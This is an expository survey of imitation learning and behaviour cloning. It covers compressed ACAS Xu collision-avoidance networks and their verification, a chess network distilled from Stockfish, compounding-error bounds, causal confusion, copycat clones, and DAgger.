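ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. For each combination of distance, angles, speeds, time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and previous advice, the table holds a score for each of five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn left or right. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) set out to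 copy a version of the table that had 120 million states and took up more than 2 gigabytes. They estimated that the copy would have to be under 120 megabytes to fit on older certified aircraft computers.

Their network took 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size. It learned all five scores because the system combines scores from several possible states when its sensors are uncertain. Training with ordinary squared error gave accurate scores but poor advice, since the best two options often score almost the same and a tiny error can swap them. They therefore penalised the network more heavily for scoring the best option too low or another option too high. This raised agreement with the table on turns from 72–74% to 90–94%.

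The network was smaller than the table, but running it was 50 times slower than looking up the table. Julian and colleagues fixed this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs for a given state, which made this version 3% faster than the table. However, in 10 million simulated encounters, the networks' near-collision rate was 1.846 per 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table.

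Two changes to the training data lowered the rate. One penalty in the table made the scores change abruptly, which networks fit badly, so the researchers removed it before training and added it back afterwards with ordinary code. The real system also adjusts the table's scores in flight, so they changed the training to preserve the best option after those adjustments. The final rate was 1.451 per 10,000, which is too close to the table's rate for the difference to mean much. The networks also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table. Still, the result is good evidence that compression need not make the system worse on average.

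### What formal verification found

Rare failures matter a great deal in aviation, and averages barely reflect them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that statements about the 45 networks hold for every input in a given range. Each network has 300 rectified linear units, and each unit is either on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Their algorithm searches for an input that violates the statement, and considers a unit's two states separately only when it has to. If it shows that no such input exists, the statement is proved, apart from a small risk of rounding error in their implementation.

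They tested ten statements. Six held on every network tested. One of these was that the system never advises "no action" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. A seventh held on 41 networks, but the check ran out of time on four. The check of an eighth ran out of time altogether. The ninth failed on 35 networks, but they judged the behaviour acceptable. The tenth failed because of a real copying error. With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", one network gave advice that disagreed with the table.

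Each of these statements concerns a single piece of advice, so none establishes that an aircraft following the advice for a minute or two will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked this by starting from every possible near-collision and working backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the system could have got there from a safe distance. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to make the check manageable, then replayed any failure on the original networks without rounding.

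They usually found a failure within a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. In the most worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes, which is a good reason to encode angles differently.

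Random testing would probably have missed many of these near-collisions. When the two aircraft started at different heights, 1.5 million random encounters contained 0.07 near-collisions on average. Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but not across its full range of speeds. Their results cover only the networks, so the original table might have caused some of the same near-collisions. A network's agreement with the controller it copies supports a claim of safety only if someone has also checked that controller.

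### A chess player without search

Chess is a harder test of copying because the teacher's strength comes from searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that strength a network could reproduce in a single pass. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one machine about 24 years.

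Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had 270 million weights. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest value. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit used for the training data, reached 2713. The 2299 rating is the fairer one to compare with Stockfish's, because both come from the same pool of opponents. With a gap of 414 points, the network would be expected to score about 8% against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its rating is lower against programs because they may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because people resign lost games that programs play on.

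*CHSM8* (2026) later tested three of these networks against Stockfish and ranked them in a different order, with the 136-million-weight network above the 270-million-weight one. Their ratings ranged from 2403 to 2584, but these are on a different scale from the earlier ratings, so they don't show that the networks improved.

Training the network on Stockfish's value for every move worked much better than behavioural cloning, in which the network learns only Stockfish's preferred move. In a comparison using small networks, the one trained on values solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, against 65.7% for the cloned one. Most of the benefit seems to come from the amount of data, as each position supplies about 29 values but only one preferred move. An automatic teacher has an advantage here, because a person can demonstrate a move but will not score every alternative in half a billion positions.

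The values also left out how many moves a forced checkmate would take. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. They dealt with this by calling Stockfish when the network's top five moves all looked almost certain to win, so the player still relied on search in those positions.

Search can also be added back after the copying. *Chessformer* (2026) copies another engine, Leela Chess Zero, into a network of 191 million weights and then uses the network inside that engine's search. Versions of Leela with such networks have won tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

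### Teachers that see more than the clone

The chess network also received only the current position, not the earlier ones. This is a problem because a game can be drawn if the same position occurs three times, so the best move may depend on the game's history. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule to catch an immediate repetition, but the network still could not plan to avoid one further ahead.

Engineers sometimes create this kind of difference on purpose. In a simulator, a controller can read the exact friction of the ground or the position of every car, and this *privileged information* makes it much easier to build or train. The engineers then train a clone to give the same actions using only the sensor readings a real machine would have.

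This works when the sensors provide the information the clone needs. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich used it for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The teacher received the shape of the ground and the forces on the feet, while the clone received a history of joint and body movements. A foot that slips or lands early changes those movements, so the clone could respond to the ground without seeing it. Dian Chen and colleagues had used the approach for simulated driving in 2019. Their teacher received a map of the road and traffic, and their clone received camera images, which usually show the same cars and traffic lights.

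It fails when they do not. Write o for everything the clone has observed, h for what only the teacher knows, and a*(o, h) for the teacher's action. As with the tree in the road, squared error pulls the clone towards the average

E[a*(o, h) | o]

over the values of h that are possible given o. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van one time in a hundred. A teacher that can see through the van brakes hard on that occasion and drives on at full speed on the other 99. The clone cannot tell them apart, so it learns to brake at about a hundredth of the necessary force. A sensible driver would slow down every time, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it never needs to.

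Luca Weihs and colleagues call this difference the *imitation gap*, and it can be very large. For example, a controller might have to choose between two identical doors, with a reward of 10 behind one and a penalty of 10 behind the other. A sign shows which is which, but reading it lowers the score by 1. The teacher is given the correct door in advance, so it always scores 10. A clone that copies its choices picks a door at random and averages 0, although a controller that read the sign would score 9. More demonstrations or a larger network would not help. Querying the teacher again would not help either, because it would only indicate the correct door.

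One way to check for the gap is to train a second clone that also receives h. If its error on held-out runs is much lower, the first clone is probably missing information. The engineer can then add a sensor or a longer history, or restrict the teacher to information the clone could obtain. If neither is possible, the clone needs a reward as well as a teacher, so that it can learn that reading the sign is worthwhile.

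## Why a clone that predicts well can still control badly

A clone can fail even when it receives all the information its teacher used. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a clone that steered a car in a video game by applying a linear formula to the screen image. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its error on the training data, so it had not just memorised the training data. It still left the road three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra recordings of the teacher's driving fixed this.

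The held-out error was misleading because the teacher had also produced the held-out recordings. They contained the situations a good driver gets into, but the clone's first mistake put the car in a different one. Researchers call this difference between the recorded situations and the ones the clone meets *distribution shift*. A clone is more likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and each mistake can lead to a situation that is even less familiar, a problem called *compounding error*. Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early attempt to supply the missing situations.

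### One mistake in a thousand

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how badly a clone can perform even when it predicts well. The analysis assumes a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a clone that disagrees with it in a fraction ε of the situations the teacher meets. A run has H steps, with one decision per step, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is off the road.

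Until its first mistake, the clone is in exactly the situations the teacher would have been in. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most ε. After that, the measured error rate no longer applies, because it describes only the teacher's situations. In the worst case the clone pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is H steps if the mistake comes first thing, H − 1 if it comes at the second decision, and so on. These add up to

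εH + ε(H − 1) + … + ε = εH(H + 1)/2

This assumes the same error rate at every step. If ε is only an average, the mistakes might all come early, and the total can reach εH². Writing J for the expected total cost of a run, the bound is

J(clone) ≤ J(teacher) + εH²

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer run gives the clone more chances to make a mistake and more steps over which a mistake can add to the loss. Syed and Schapire reach the same result by a shorter argument in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most εH, and one run can lose at most H. For teachers that sometimes choose at random, their bound on the loss is proportional to √ε, so halving it requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. If the teacher is close to optimal, the bound is proportional to ε again, though it grows faster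 with the horizon.

With a mistake probability of ε = 0.001 per step and a run of H = 100 steps, a clone that cannot recover from its mistakes loses about 5 steps per run on average. If each mistake affects only the step on which it happens, and the clone is back in a familiar situation on the next step, it loses an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps. The difference grows with the length of the task. Over 1,000 steps, the clone that cannot recover loses about 368 steps on average, compared with 1 for the clone that can.

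In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe the range between these cases with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The total loss is at most uεH. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon H.

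However, ε in this second bound is the error rate in the situations the *clone* reaches. Recordings of the teacher don't measure that rate, and the teacher's ability to recover doesn't help a clone that has never seen a recovery. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, described in the next section, to collect the teacher's actions in the situations the clone reaches.

Bagnell adds that H is best understood as how long the effects of one mistake can last. A clone that drives for an hour may have an effective horizon of a few seconds if the car is easy to bring back into its lane.

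### When a longer task needs no more demonstrations

Clones with the same error rate of 0.001 can perform very differently, depending on how their mistakes are distributed across runs. In a thousand runs of 100 decisions each, such a clone makes about 100 mistakes. If each mistake falls in a different run, 100 runs go wrong and the average loss is about 5 steps per run. If all the mistakes fall in one run, only that run is lost and the average loss is 0.1 steps. The quadratic bound has to allow for the first case because it uses only the error rate.

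In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, got a better result by bounding the chance that the clone departs from the teacher *anywhere* in a run. Up to the first departure, clone and teacher produce the same run, so this chance is the same whether one follows the teacher or the clone. Distribution shift therefore drops out of the calculation. They then showed that minimising the negative log-likelihood, the standard loss for networks that output probabilities, keeps the chance of a departure below a limit that doesn't depend directly on the length of the run. For a teacher that never acts at random, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

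J(teacher) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

J now stands for total reward instead of cost, R is the highest total reward possible in one run, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent.

One of those policies must be the teacher's own. The same network must also act at every step, because ln|Π| itself grows with the horizon if each step has a separate network. The scaling of the reward matters too. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, then R = 1 and the horizon disappears from the formula. If every step can earn 1, then R = H and the loss grows in proportion to H. The bounds scale as follows:

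| | One network for all steps | A separate network for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per run (R = 1) | 1/n | H/n |
| A reward at every step (R = H) | H/n | H²/n |

A teacher whose actions are partly random is harder to copy, and the loss shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. With such a teacher and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as H², even for a single network. It grows only as H if no single action changes the teacher's expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

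Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, and on the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of 50 to 300. They scaled the rewards so that long and short runs were comparable. With the same number of demonstrations, the walker's clones lost about as much on long runs as on short ones, and the BeamRider clones did slightly better on long runs. Small experiments on text generation gave mostly similar but less clear results.

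The formula shows how the guarantee scales, but it is almost useless for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. If ALVINN's roughly 5,000 weights take 32 bits each, ln|Π| is about 111,000, and guaranteeing a loss below a tenth of R would take nearly nine million demonstrations, whereas ALVINN needed only five minutes of driving.

This result overturns the belief that cloning inherently requires demonstrations in proportion to the square of the horizon, and that only querying the teacher can avoid this. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-state task in which no method, with or without queries, can do better than H/n. But their result doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell's bound, which is still correct when only ε is known about the clone. One departure can still ruin a run, and the result changes only our understanding of how many demonstrations it takes to make departures rare.

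### Where the horizon comes back

In 2020, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that quadratic growth in the horizon H is sometimes unavoidable. For any method that learns from N demonstrations, they constructed a task with |S| states in which the method loses at least |S|H²/N, up to a constant factor. Cloning loses no more than that on any task, so no method improves on it in the worst case.

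In this task, each state has one right action, which moves the machine to a new state drawn at random. Any other action sends it to a dead end, where it receives no reward for the rest of the run. Some states are so rare that the demonstrations are likely to miss them, and a learner that reaches one has to guess. Querying the teacher doesn't help, because the learner must follow the teacher's advice to keep reaching informative states, and that produces the same data as a demonstration.

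The two results are compatible because Rajaraman and colleagues let the teacher follow a different rule at every step (the bottom right cell of the table). The teacher's action in a state at step 3 then gives no information about the right action in that state at step 4. Most real clones use one network for every step, so Foster's assumption is closer to practice on this point.

Rajaraman and colleagues also looked at the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound could not be improved. A clone trained on a single demonstration solves it perfectly. The example proves that a policy with error rate ε *can* lose εH², but not that cloning would produce such a policy.

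Foster's assumption that the network can reproduce the teacher exactly is harder to defend. Bagnell had called such assumptions generally far too strict. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that wear and manufacturing flaws make even two robots of the same model differ, so actions that suit one may not suit the other. When no available policy matches the teacher, the error can again depend on the horizon H. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), training on log-likelihood can then multiply the smallest achievable mismatch by roughly H.

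The answer also depends on how the mismatch is measured. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which log-likelihood training reduces. By that measure, the mismatch is no longer multiplied by the horizon H, but the error from having too few demonstrations grows with H. Noise in the teacher's answers also causes problems. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) constructs a task in which some of those answers are corrupted, and the true difference between clone and teacher can grow with the square root of H even when the measured difference is small.

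### When actions are numbers

Counting mistakes makes sense when the actions are separate options, such as left and right, but a steering angle is a number that a clone will almost never match exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe a simple case in which n samples are enough to learn the teacher's rule to within about 1/n, yet the learned action is never exactly right. Every action then counts as a mistake, so ε = 1 and the bounds above are useless. The clone's performance depends instead on whether small errors grow or die out.

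Suppose a machine's deviation from its target grows by a tenth at every step unless the controller acts, so that x becomes 1.1x + u. The teacher uses u = −0.2x, which turns the factor 1.1 into 0.9. One clone has learned this correction but adds an error of 0.001 at every step. Starting from the target, its deviation stays within

0.001 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01

A second clone makes the same constant error but has lost the correction, so the factor is still 1.1. After 100 steps its deviation is

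0.001 × (1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 138

The two clones have nearly the same error on held-out recordings, because a good teacher keeps x small. If x never exceeds 0.005 in the recordings, the teacher's correction never exceeds 0.001, and leaving it out adds at most 0.001 to the error. The guarantees for copies of model predictive control in the previous section avoid this problem because they rely on tests of the copy's error in the situations that the copy would reach.

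This machine runs away if nobody controls it. Simchowitz and colleagues proved the more surprising result that errors can grow exponentially even when the machine settles down by itself and also settles down under the teacher. Their argument rests on two machines that look the same in the demonstrations. With one choice of numbers, the machines have two state variables, x and y, and two controls, u and v:

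- Machine A: x becomes 1.5x + 0.75y + u, and y becomes −0.75x + v.
- Machine B: x becomes −0.875x + 0.75y + u, and y becomes v.

Both machines return to zero without any control. In machine A, the 1.5 alone would make x grow, but the exchange between x and y damps it. Each machine has a teacher that brings it to zero at once. In the demonstrations, x is zero whenever the two machines could be told apart, and there both teachers set u = −0.75y, which cancels the effect of y on x.

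A clone that has learned this uses u = −0.75y + ax, and the demonstrations don't determine a. In machine A, x is multiplied by 1.5 + a at every step, so it shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5. In machine B, the factor is a − 0.875, so a must be between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of a works for both, so the clone will be unstable on at least one of the machines. The full construction also includes a first action that the clone can learn only approximately, and the error leaves x slightly away from zero, which starts the growth.

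In the resulting family of tasks, the error in control is at least about 1.05ᴴ times the error on the demonstrations, up to a constant and until it reaches a ceiling. For H = 100, that factor is about 131. The bound holds for every training method whose only data are the demonstrations, even if the method is also given the reward. It requires the learned policy to be smooth, to depend only on the current state, and to be either deterministic or random with the same noise in every state.

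Simchowitz and colleagues then trained networks on a simulated machine of this kind. As training went on, the networks' error on held-out data fell but they controlled the machine worse, so choosing the version with the lowest held-out error would have been a mistake. Over 30 steps, random actions did better than every trained network, because they let the machine settle by itself.

The machine in the theorem was designed to be difficult, and the walker in Foster's experiments, which also has continuous actions, showed no exponential growth in deviation. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a typical robot clone will fail this way, but it does show that a clone can fail even with a low prediction error, a smooth teacher and a stable machine. Plotting the clone's deviation on a logarithmic scale against time is a simple check, since exponential growth appears as a straight line.

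### Remedies with some theory behind them

The best-supported remedy is to record more varied situations. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning keeps errors from growing exponentially if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path, the policies are smooth, and the teacher stabilises the machine, which need not be stable by itself. One way to get such data is to add random disturbances while the teacher is in control. In the 1.1x example, pushing x to 0.5 would make the teacher's correction 0.1, so a clone that omitted it would have an obvious error.

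Action chunks, the short sequences of actions that many robot clones carry out before predicting again, can also help. In the simulated test, chunks of four and eight actions reduced the growth of errors. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the machine's own stability, which damps errors while a chunk is running. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows up by studying both chunks and more exploratory recordings as remedies. Chunks are riskier on a machine that is unstable on its own. In the 1.1x example, a disturbance at the start of an eight-step chunk would more than double before the clone could respond.

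A more flexible policy can avoid the failure described by the theorem, at least in simple cases. Suppose a machine multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the clone has no information about which. A fixed smooth rule fails on one of the two, but a clone that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x brings x to zero within two steps. Choosing between them at random usually works too. At each step, x reaches zero with probability one half, although it keeps growing in a few runs. This may partly explain why diffusion policies, which start from random noise, did better than regression in the simulated test even though the teacher had only one way of acting.

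For unstable machines with enough state variables, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method, however flexible, can avoid exponential growth in error on every task if it learns only from the teacher's ordinary runs.

Knowing how the machine responds to actions also helps, because an engineer with an accurate model can reject any clone that doesn't stabilise it. For tasks with a finite number of states, Rajaraman and colleagues used this knowledge to reduce the worst-case loss from |S|H²/N to |S|H¹·⁵/N, where |S| is the number of states, H is the number of steps in a run and N is the number of demonstrations. Their method copies the teacher in recorded states. In other states, it chooses actions that make its runs resemble a second set of demonstrations.

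### Braking because the brake light is on

Some clones fail on roads they have seen many times. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone trained on pictures of the road and dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. But once the clone is driving, the light comes on only when the clone brakes, so a clone that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. A second clone, trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered, has to use the road and drives well.

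This is *causal confusion*, in which the clone relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action without causing it. ALVINN similarly relied on a ditch, but the ditch stayed in place. The brake light is worse because the clone's own actions control it, so the association that held throughout the recordings breaks as soon as the clone takes over.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), a one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations and gave one of each pair an extra input, the teacher's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out data, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to control equally well or never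 managed it. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out loss and the score.

An earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reanalysed, shows the same pattern without an artificial cue. One clone received the car's recent path as well as an overhead view, and the other received only the view:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
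| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The clearest sign of causal confusion is an input that improves prediction but worsens control. Training and testing a separate network for every combination of inputs is impractical, because n inputs allow 2ⁿ combinations, or about a billion for 30 inputs. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained a single network with random inputs hidden, and gave it a list of the hidden ones as an extra input. They then ran it on the task with different combinations of inputs and used linear regression on the scores to estimate which inputs helped.

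On MountainCar and the hopper, this method found the right inputs within tens of runs. It also restored the lost performance in Pong and UpNDown and improved Enduro. The method needs inputs that can be hidden separately, so for the games De Haan and colleagues first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. They also tried a version without scores, in which they asked the teacher what it would do in the situations where the combinations of inputs disagreed most, then picked the combination that best matched its answers. This worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the games. They had planted the misleading cue in all five tasks, so these results don't establish that the method would work on a real car.

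*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a method that needs neither scores nor a teacher who answers questions. The method varies the starting state of each run and uses the results to decide which inputs to hide. On the pole and cart, the resulting clone performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand, while ordinary cloning struggled. The method may hide more inputs than necessary, though varying the starting state reduces this problem.

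Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that one earlier work denied this and blamed distribution shift driven by feedback. The two explanations overlap, since a misleading cue does harm only when the situations change, and recording the teacher's actions in the situations the clone reaches can help with both. The distinction is still useful in practice, because covering the dashboard fixes the brake-light clone without new data but would not help a clone that has never seen the edge of the road.

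### Repeating the last action

The most common misleading cue is the teacher's previous action. Suppose a driver makes fifty decisions a second and switches between braking and not braking once every ten seconds. A clone that always repeats the driver's last action is right 499 times out of 500, an error rate of 0.002. But when the clone is driving, the last action is its own, so it never starts or stops braking.

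*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies this as the *copycat problem*. Leaving the previous action out of the inputs often doesn't solve the problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that clones commonly reconstruct that action from a history of observations. For example, two pictures in a row may be enough to tell whether the car is already slowing down. This helps explain why many earlier studies found that clones with a history did worse than clones with only the current observation, even though the history contains useful information. Even when history improves a clone, copying can still keep it from performing as well as it could.

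*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who comes into view. The teacher brakes at once, while the copycat brakes late or not at all. The copycat's training and held-out errors are both low because such moments are rare. A better test is to calculate held-out error only for the moments when the teacher's action changes, since the copycat in this example would be wrong at every one of them.

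A related failure, called the *inertia problem*, affects cars that have stopped. The recordings contain long waits at traffic lights, with zero speed and no acceleration. A clone that receives speed as an input can learn to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero, and then fail to move when the light turns green. A test that starts with the car already moving can easily miss this.

### Goals that the recording leaves out

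An operator also knows what the task is for, and this may not be in the data. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a person teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It will then succeed in every arrangement it was trained on and in held-out runs from the same kitchen, but fail when someone moves the bowl.

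Sometimes nothing in the recording indicates the teacher's goal, as when a driver turns left at a junction one day and right the next because the destinations differ. Recording more trips lowers the clone's held-out error elsewhere, but the error at the junction stays high. The missing information is the teacher's own intention, rather than information about the world as in the previous section's imitation gap, and the operator can often state that intention.

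Recording the goal is only a partial solution, because a clone can ignore it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes general-purpose robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the written instruction. One explanation it cites is that the large amount of visual information outweighs the few words of the instruction. If every picture of a sink in the training data comes with an instruction to wash a cup, the instruction doesn't help predict the robot's actions. An engineer can test for this problem by giving the robot different instructions in the same scene and seeing whether its actions change. Recording several tasks in each scene makes the instruction necessary for predicting the actions during training.

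The same 2026 work reports that each known form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another form. The general remedy it gives is querying the teacher while the clone is running, which takes a lot of time or computation.

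## Putting the clone in control and correcting it

To query the teacher while the clone runs, engineers have to put an imperfect clone in control. They can limit the danger by handing over control in stages, and they can turn the clone's mistakes into new training data.

### Before the clone runs alone

For a clone that will drive a car, the easiest test is to measure its prediction error on held-out recorded runs, but this can't show how its errors compound, because the clone's actions don't change the recordings.

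In a simulator, the clone's commands change what happens next. The engineer can run the clone thousands of times and start it in positions a careful driver would never be in, such as half off the road. A clone that fails here probably needs more work, but success only shows that it can drive the simulated car. The real car may have problems that the simulator leaves out, such as a dirty camera, worn tyres, and a delay between command and movement.

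The clone can then run in the real car while a person drives. It computes steering from the live camera images, which the computer records but doesn't carry out. This catches practical faults, such as a camera that has moved since the recordings or a network that computes steering too late. It also collects the moments when the clone's steering differs from the driver's, so that an engineer can check which differences matter. However, the driver still determines where the car goes, so the test doesn't reveal compounding errors, and a copycat clone that just repeats the driver's last action would look excellent.

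Only live control tests how the real machine responds to the clone. A person has to be ready to take over, and the first runs should be slow enough for that person to intervene in time. At 20 metres per second, a car covers about 20 metres in the second or so that a surprised driver needs to react. After a takeover, nobody knows whether the clone would have recovered by itself, so the cautious choice is to count every takeover as a failure.

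### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A clone that fails in 1% of runs would complete 300 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Twenty such runs show only that the rate is below about 14%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one run fails, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 473 runs instead of 300.

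The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble the clone's later work. Three hundred runs on dry roads don't show how the clone will drive on ice. The calculation also applies to one fixed clone. Retraining produces a different controller, so strictly speaking the count of test runs starts again from zero. Testing ten clones and reporting only the one with the fewest failures is also misleading, because it may just have been lucky.

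### DAgger

If the roles in silent running are reversed, so that the clone drives and the teacher's choices go into the recording, the result is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues give it as a loop:

1. Record the teacher doing the task and train a first clone.
2. Let the clone do the task, and keep the observations it receives.
3. Ask the teacher what they would have done at each of those observations.
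4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new clone on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the clone that performs best in validation.

If the first clone drifts half a metre to the right, the next training set contains the view from there, paired with the driver's answer, "steer left". But an early clone may spend most of its run stuck in a ditch, which produces a lot of useless data. Step 2 can therefore carry out the teacher's action with probability β at each decision, and the clone's action otherwise, with β shrinking towards zero over the rounds.

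The guarantee improves on the quadratic bound for plain cloning. After enough rounds, at least one of the clones satisfies

J(clone) ≤ J(teacher) + uHε + a constant

J is again an expected cost, H is the horizon, and u is still the most that one wrong action can add to the expected cost if the teacher then takes over. The new ε is the error of the best single policy on the situations that the clones reached across all rounds.

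The argument depends on retraining with all the data. Under the right conditions, the clones' average error over many rounds comes close to the error of the best single policy chosen afterwards using all the data. Methods with this property are called *no-regret*. Each clone's error is measured in the situations it reached itself, so if the average is low, at least one clone must have a low error in its own situations, which is what the bound requires.

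The conditions are fairly strict. The loss must be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Linear regression with a penalty on large weights qualifies, but a neural network doesn't. The number of rounds must grow about as fast as uH, and the proof assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a few runs per round, the simplest version of the proof requires the number of rounds to grow with u²H². ε may not be small, since it depends on whether a single policy can fit every situation the clones encountered.

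Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart round a floating track, where a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. The clone used a linear formula to choose the steering from a 25 by 19 pixel image five times a second. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 pairs. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random between the clones from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

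In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The clone received features of the screen and chose which of four buttons to press. Plain cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's clones also got stuck, but they learned to get free because the planner supplied the buttons it would have pressed there. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, they traveled an average of 2,980 units when the planner acted only in the first round. Halving β each round raised this slightly to 3,030, perhaps because the planner's occasional actions freed Mario and produced more varied data.

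### When the clone's own situations mislead it

DAgger can also do worse than plain cloning. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example with three successive decisions. The clone can only learn to go always left or always right, and always left is better. But if the clone goes right at the first decision, it reaches a part of the task where the teacher also answers "right" for the other two. Each run then adds one "left" and two "rights" to the data, so retraining produces the same always-right clone. If an unlucky first set of demonstrations produces that clone, DAgger never corrects it, whereas enough ordinary demonstrations would lead to the always-left policy.

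A more flexible clone could avoid this problem by outputting "left" first and "right" later. But flexible clones may also need DAgger less. Laskey and colleagues compared DAgger with plain cloning on 100 random grid mazes, using a perfect automatic teacher. DAgger clearly did better when the clone was a linear classifier, but the two methods learned at the same rate when the clone was a deep decision tree that could represent the teacher's policy. This agrees with a later result by Foster and colleagues for networks that can reproduce the teacher exactly.

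### Why people give poor answers

The planner in the Mario experiment could give a precise action for any situation, which people find much harder to do. Laskey and colleagues asked ten Berkeley students to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. For plain cloning, each student gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For DAgger, each gave 20 demonstrations and then labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, using a mouse to mark the right movement on a half-speed video. The plain clones succeeded about 60% of the time and the DAgger clones about 40%.

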